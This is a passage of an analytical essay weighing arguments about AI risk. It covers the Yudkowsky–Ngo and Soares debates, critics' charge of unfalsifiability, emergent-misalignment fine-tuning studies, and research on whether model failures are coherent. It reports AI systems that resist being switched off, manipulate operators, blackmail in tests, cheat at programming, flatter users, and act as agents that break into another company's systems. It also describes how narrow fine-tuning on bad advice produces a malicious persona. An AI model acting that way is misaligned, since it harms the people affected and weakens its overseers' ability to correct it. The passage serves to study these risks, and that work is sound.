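Soares thought the disagreement was partly about how useful shallow systems would get before dangerous things happened. In an earlier conversation, he had asked whether there would be a fairly long period in which AI was not yet frightening. Researchers could use that period to study those systems and learn to control them before frightening ones arrived. If the period is short, researchers will have little practice before they have to get the dangerous systems right.

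The two debaters meant different things by "useful". Ngo expected early systems to create great wealth, produce scientific advances and make people take the danger more seriously. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that would let its builders stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. He thought others would be able to build one within three months to two years. He said safety alone was not enough, since a rock is very safe but nobody knows how to save the world with one. By his standard, even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not be useful.

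Ngo also thought that the ability to affect the world comes in degrees, and that good science needs much less of it than running a company. Yudkowsky answered that the machinery matters more than the amount. He said that asking people in the sixteenth century for one mRNA vaccine is not much different from asking them for a hundred million. He granted that a system might be less dangerous than an active scientist if it only analysed data from a particle collider that it had neither built nor run. But he couldn't think of a way to save the world with such a system.

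Ngo suggested making the question more precise by asking how much extra reward a system learning to design nanomachines would get from starting to model people, compared with getting better at nanomachines. If the answer is very little, there is little reason to expect training to teach it about people. Yudkowsky replied that humans never got any reproductive benefit from nuclear power plants either. Still, although he did not expect it, he counted a nanoengineer that was made of memorised patterns and never understood the wider world, including people, among the more plausible miracles.

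Some abilities might also be missing because nobody trained them. Ngo thought developers could prevent long-term coherence, for instance, by training systems in settings where a long attention span brought no benefit. Yudkowsky listed a similar tactic, but warned that limiting memory doesn't help if information about the past leaks through some other route. Notes are an obvious route, and today's models write many of them. Ngo may well be right that untrained abilities stay weak, but this offers little protection because customers want AI that can finish long projects, which gives developers a strong reason to train for it.

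### Consequentialism without a mind

Consequentialism, as Yudkowsky uses the word, need not involve any thought about consequences. A person placed in different environments gets food in each, so something inside them must in effect be searching for movements that end in a meal. He also suggested imagining a faulty time machine that produces whatever outputs will lead to more paperclips. It has no mind and wants nothing, but it would endanger its operators if their deaths would lead to more paperclips.

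Ngo tried to distinguish a planner from an agent. A planner might take a description of a situation and a goal, and return a plan that would work there, without trying to achieve anything itself. Yudkowsky agreed that such a system would be somewhat safer, if training could produce it, but thought it would become dangerous as soon as somebody described the real world to it. Ngo then asked whether training could make a system spend 99 per cent of its effort on the problem and only 1 per cent on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky thought 1 per cent was still too much, and that the share would have to be so small that the system never finished a thought about how to kill its operators.

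If a machine is dangerous because of the work it can do, as Yudkowsky says, then one made of shallow rules is as dangerous as a deep thinker that can do the same work. The Sokoban network, for example, plans on a small board by repeatedly extending a path by a square or so. Depth matters to his argument only because he claims that rules like these can't do enough.

Ngo's broader complaint was that Yudkowsky trusted one abstraction too far. In a later conversation, they discussed moral instincts, such as the instinct not to kill, which people don't experience as a means to anything. Yudkowsky said this was because people know themselves imperfectly, and he didn't consider it a departure from consequentialism. He may be right, but if behaviour counts as consequentialist even when the person sees no purpose in it, it is hard to say what would count as an exception.

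### Do aims spread as far as abilities?

Yudkowsky accepted that developers might build a system that could drive blue cars but refused to. Such a system would be safe only if it refused in every situation where it had the ability. In 2022 Soares argued that the refusal would not extend that far, because capabilities generalise further than alignment.

His reason is that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully, just as different problems about sharing apples use the same arithmetic. He pictures these lessons as a well that a system slides into once it gets close. Nothing similar pulls the system's aims towards the ones its developers wanted, because accurate thinking is useful for almost any aim. Someone who is wrong about where a bridge is will get wet whatever they wanted on the other side, which gives them reason to correct their belief about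 the bridge but not to change their aim.

Soares imagined a company that trains AI systems in video games. The systems pursue objectives described in English, let certain characters remove them from a game, and answer moral questions correctly. Then one of them begins to master fields far outside its training, an event he calls a "sharp left turn". It has learned not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely, and this carries over because it helps with any aim, but its willingness to let people switch it off does not, because a system that is off can't achieve anything.

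He cites human evolution as a precedent. Natural selection favoured whatever spread people's genes, and so gave people hunger and sexual desire. When people became clever enough to understand this, they still wanted food and sex for their own sake, and they invented condoms so that they could have sex without reproducing.

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at around 5 per cent, objected to this use of evolution in a 2023 reply to Yudkowsky. He argued that evolution shapes how a brain learns but has very little direct influence on what it learns. A modern person is therefore a new learner with new experiences, whereas an AI system in use is the same one that its developers trained. Pope said people like ice cream because eating it sets off a reward in the brain, which makes them more inclined to eat it again. He concluded that AI developers should avoid rewarding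 bad actions, though he didn't claim this was easy, since they often use learned reward functions whose exact shape they don't know. He also expected human values to be easier to instil than strange aims, because there are so many examples of people acting on human values.

Pope's objection weakens the evolutionary precedent a lot, and Soares offers no other case of a mind whose abilities generalised further than its aims. It weakens the argument about accurate thinking less, because that argument doesn't rely on evolution. The asymmetry between abilities and aims is still plausible, but there is little evidence about its size. Developers can correct a wrong aim in training if they can see that it is wrong, so the danger depends a lot on whether the system's behaviour shows it.

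### Can anything count against the argument?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, accused Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory that no observation could refute. The three run Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the dispute. They complained that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies on parables, and that a theory whose predictions are all about superintelligence can't be tested before it is too late. People give AI systems new tools every day in situations their training never covered, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone.

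Yudkowsky and Soares cited real misbehaviour as evidence of alien drives, including blackmail in a test, cheating at programming and extreme flattery. Barnett and his co-authors replied that this behaviour is thoroughly human. They also dismissed the idea that friendly models may only be playing a part. They argued that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office could be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence.

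Soares had considered a version of this charge in 2022. He said in advance that a model's success at moral questions would not reassure him, because a system can learn those answers as it learns any others. A technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind. He might also change it if AI passed certain levels of ability without a sharp turn, though he couldn't say which levels and hoped to recognise them when they came. He admitted that most of the evidence he expected before the danger had already arrived, so people who were still sceptical would probably stay sceptical until it was too late.

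The charge of unfalsifiability is too strong for the whole argument. Yudkowsky's forecasts about what shallow systems could do were refutable, and events have gone against at least one of them. The charge fits the claim about aims much better, since Soares could not name an observation that would come in time to count against it. But human-like misbehaviour isn't very reassuring. One reader of the essay pointed out that a superintelligent person with selfish preferences would also be a disaster.

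Barnett and colleagues expect AI to spend a long time in a middle state where, like Microsoft, it can't take over the world but nobody can easily switch it off. During that time people could find faults and fix them, as OpenAI did from GPT-1 to GPT-5. This is in effect an answer to the question Soares asked in 2021. On this view, the length of the middle period matters more than whether the final systems are deep.

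### Bad car advice and bank robbery

The best evidence that narrow training can have broad effects comes from a 2025 study by Jan Betley and colleagues. They gave GPT-4o a short extra round of training, called fine-tuning, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

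Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same result at OpenAI with wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Correct advice had no such effect. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more harm than obviously wrong advice.

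Reinforcement learning also produced the effect in o3-mini, though it gave the model only a score for each answer and no examples to copy. The scores could hardly have held enough information to create a malicious character from nothing. Wang and colleagues suspected that the training had activated something already in the model, and in GPT-4o they found a likely candidate, a feature they called a "toxic persona" that became more active after the bad training. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the fine-tuned versions better behaved.

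Later studies found that the effect is broad but uneven. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) tested a small model, OLMo 3 7B, on 44 questions. More than 95 per cent of its answers were acceptable before fine-tuning, and more than 40 per cent were misaligned afterwards. The model gave the most bad answers to questions about safety and harm, but it also gave some to questions about everyday relationships. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the training schedule to see whether a model could learn the narrow lesson equally well without becoming broadly misaligned, and found no strong example. They could also use the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would get misaligned answers.

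This looks a lot like the red car. The trainers asked for bad advice about one subject, and apparently the easiest way for the model to give it was to become worse in general. Yudkowsky's side can fairly claim that developers may not get the narrow behaviour they train for, and that they won't be able to tell from the training data how far the behaviour will spread.

But the training spread a character and gave the model no new ability. The character probably came from human writing, which fits Pope and Barnett's view better than the idea of alien drives. It was also easy to remove. Wang and colleagues undid the effect of the insecure code with about 200 harmless examples, and harmless data could help even when it had nothing to do with alignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that 40 good examples were enough for a sharp improvement when Qwen2.5-14B was switched back and forth between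 bad and good training.

Good behaviour therefore spread about as readily as bad. This counts against the view that alignment always generalises poorly, though Soares could answer that his claim is about much more capable systems. He could add that a model's apparent character isn't very deep if a few dozen examples can change it.

### Coherent or random failures?

A system that pursues the wrong goal should fail in a consistent direction, while one that loses track of its task should fail differently each time. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested which pattern current models show. They usually gave a model each task at least 30 times and divided its error into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which changes between attempts. They define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance, so a model that always chooses the same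 wrong answer scores 0.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, and the tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder tasks take longer, so difficulty could have explained this, and the researchers therefore split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were about as accurate but much more incoherent. This gives some support to Ngo's expectation that AI would lose coherence over long tasks.

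Model size had no consistent effect on coherence. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed the same or rose, though the trend was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained networks of various sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger networks learned the correct target more quickly than they learned to move towards it consistently. Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

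This is evidence against the idea that more capable systems automatically become more coherent. But the measure can make a consistent failure look random if the failure is rare. Suppose a model gives the right answer nine times in ten and the same wrong answer the tenth time. With error measured as squared distance from the right answer, as in one version the researchers used, 90 per cent of this model's error is variance. A system that sabotaged its operators in the same way in one run out of ten would also look mostly incoherent.

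Random errors are also easier to remove. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers divided the variance by the number of answers and left the bias unchanged. If four fifths of a model's error is variance, averaging 32 answers removes more than three quarters of the total error, and bias makes up almost nine tenths of the rest. Better checking could therefore leave mainly the consistent failures. The researchers note that averaging is often impractical for actions in the world, because nobody can reset the world and try again.

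The tasks also had clear right answers, so the models had little opportunity to learn the wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues say that where developers reward the wrong thing, consistent errors could come to dominate as models improve. Agents can also act together towards something nobody asked for. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) how OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July.

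### Danger without depth

A model can do harm by imitating someone with a goal. Human writing includes many schemers, and a model that has learned to continue their stories can also act like them when it controls a bank account or a computer. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini models for bad answers, and some of the models mentioned a different character in their chains of thought, such as a "bad boy persona". A blackmail email can harm its victim even if the model that sent it was only imitating a blackmailer. Shallow imitation may limit how long a model can keep up a plan, but many harmful acts take only a few steps.

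People can also supply the goal. Yudkowsky remarked in 2021 that once AI can do something, it can soon do more of it than the whole human species. Ngo had argued that people would fill in whatever AI could not do. Scientists can do this, but so can criminals, who can choose the target, make the plan and have the model write the messages or code. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but a model can have the skill without having learned to refuse. OpenAI's researchers, for example, had a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests.

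Unreliable heuristics are less of an obstacle to an attacker than to an engineer. An engineer can't use a method that works once in 1,000 tries, but a fraudster who sends a million messages with that success rate still finds a thousand victims.
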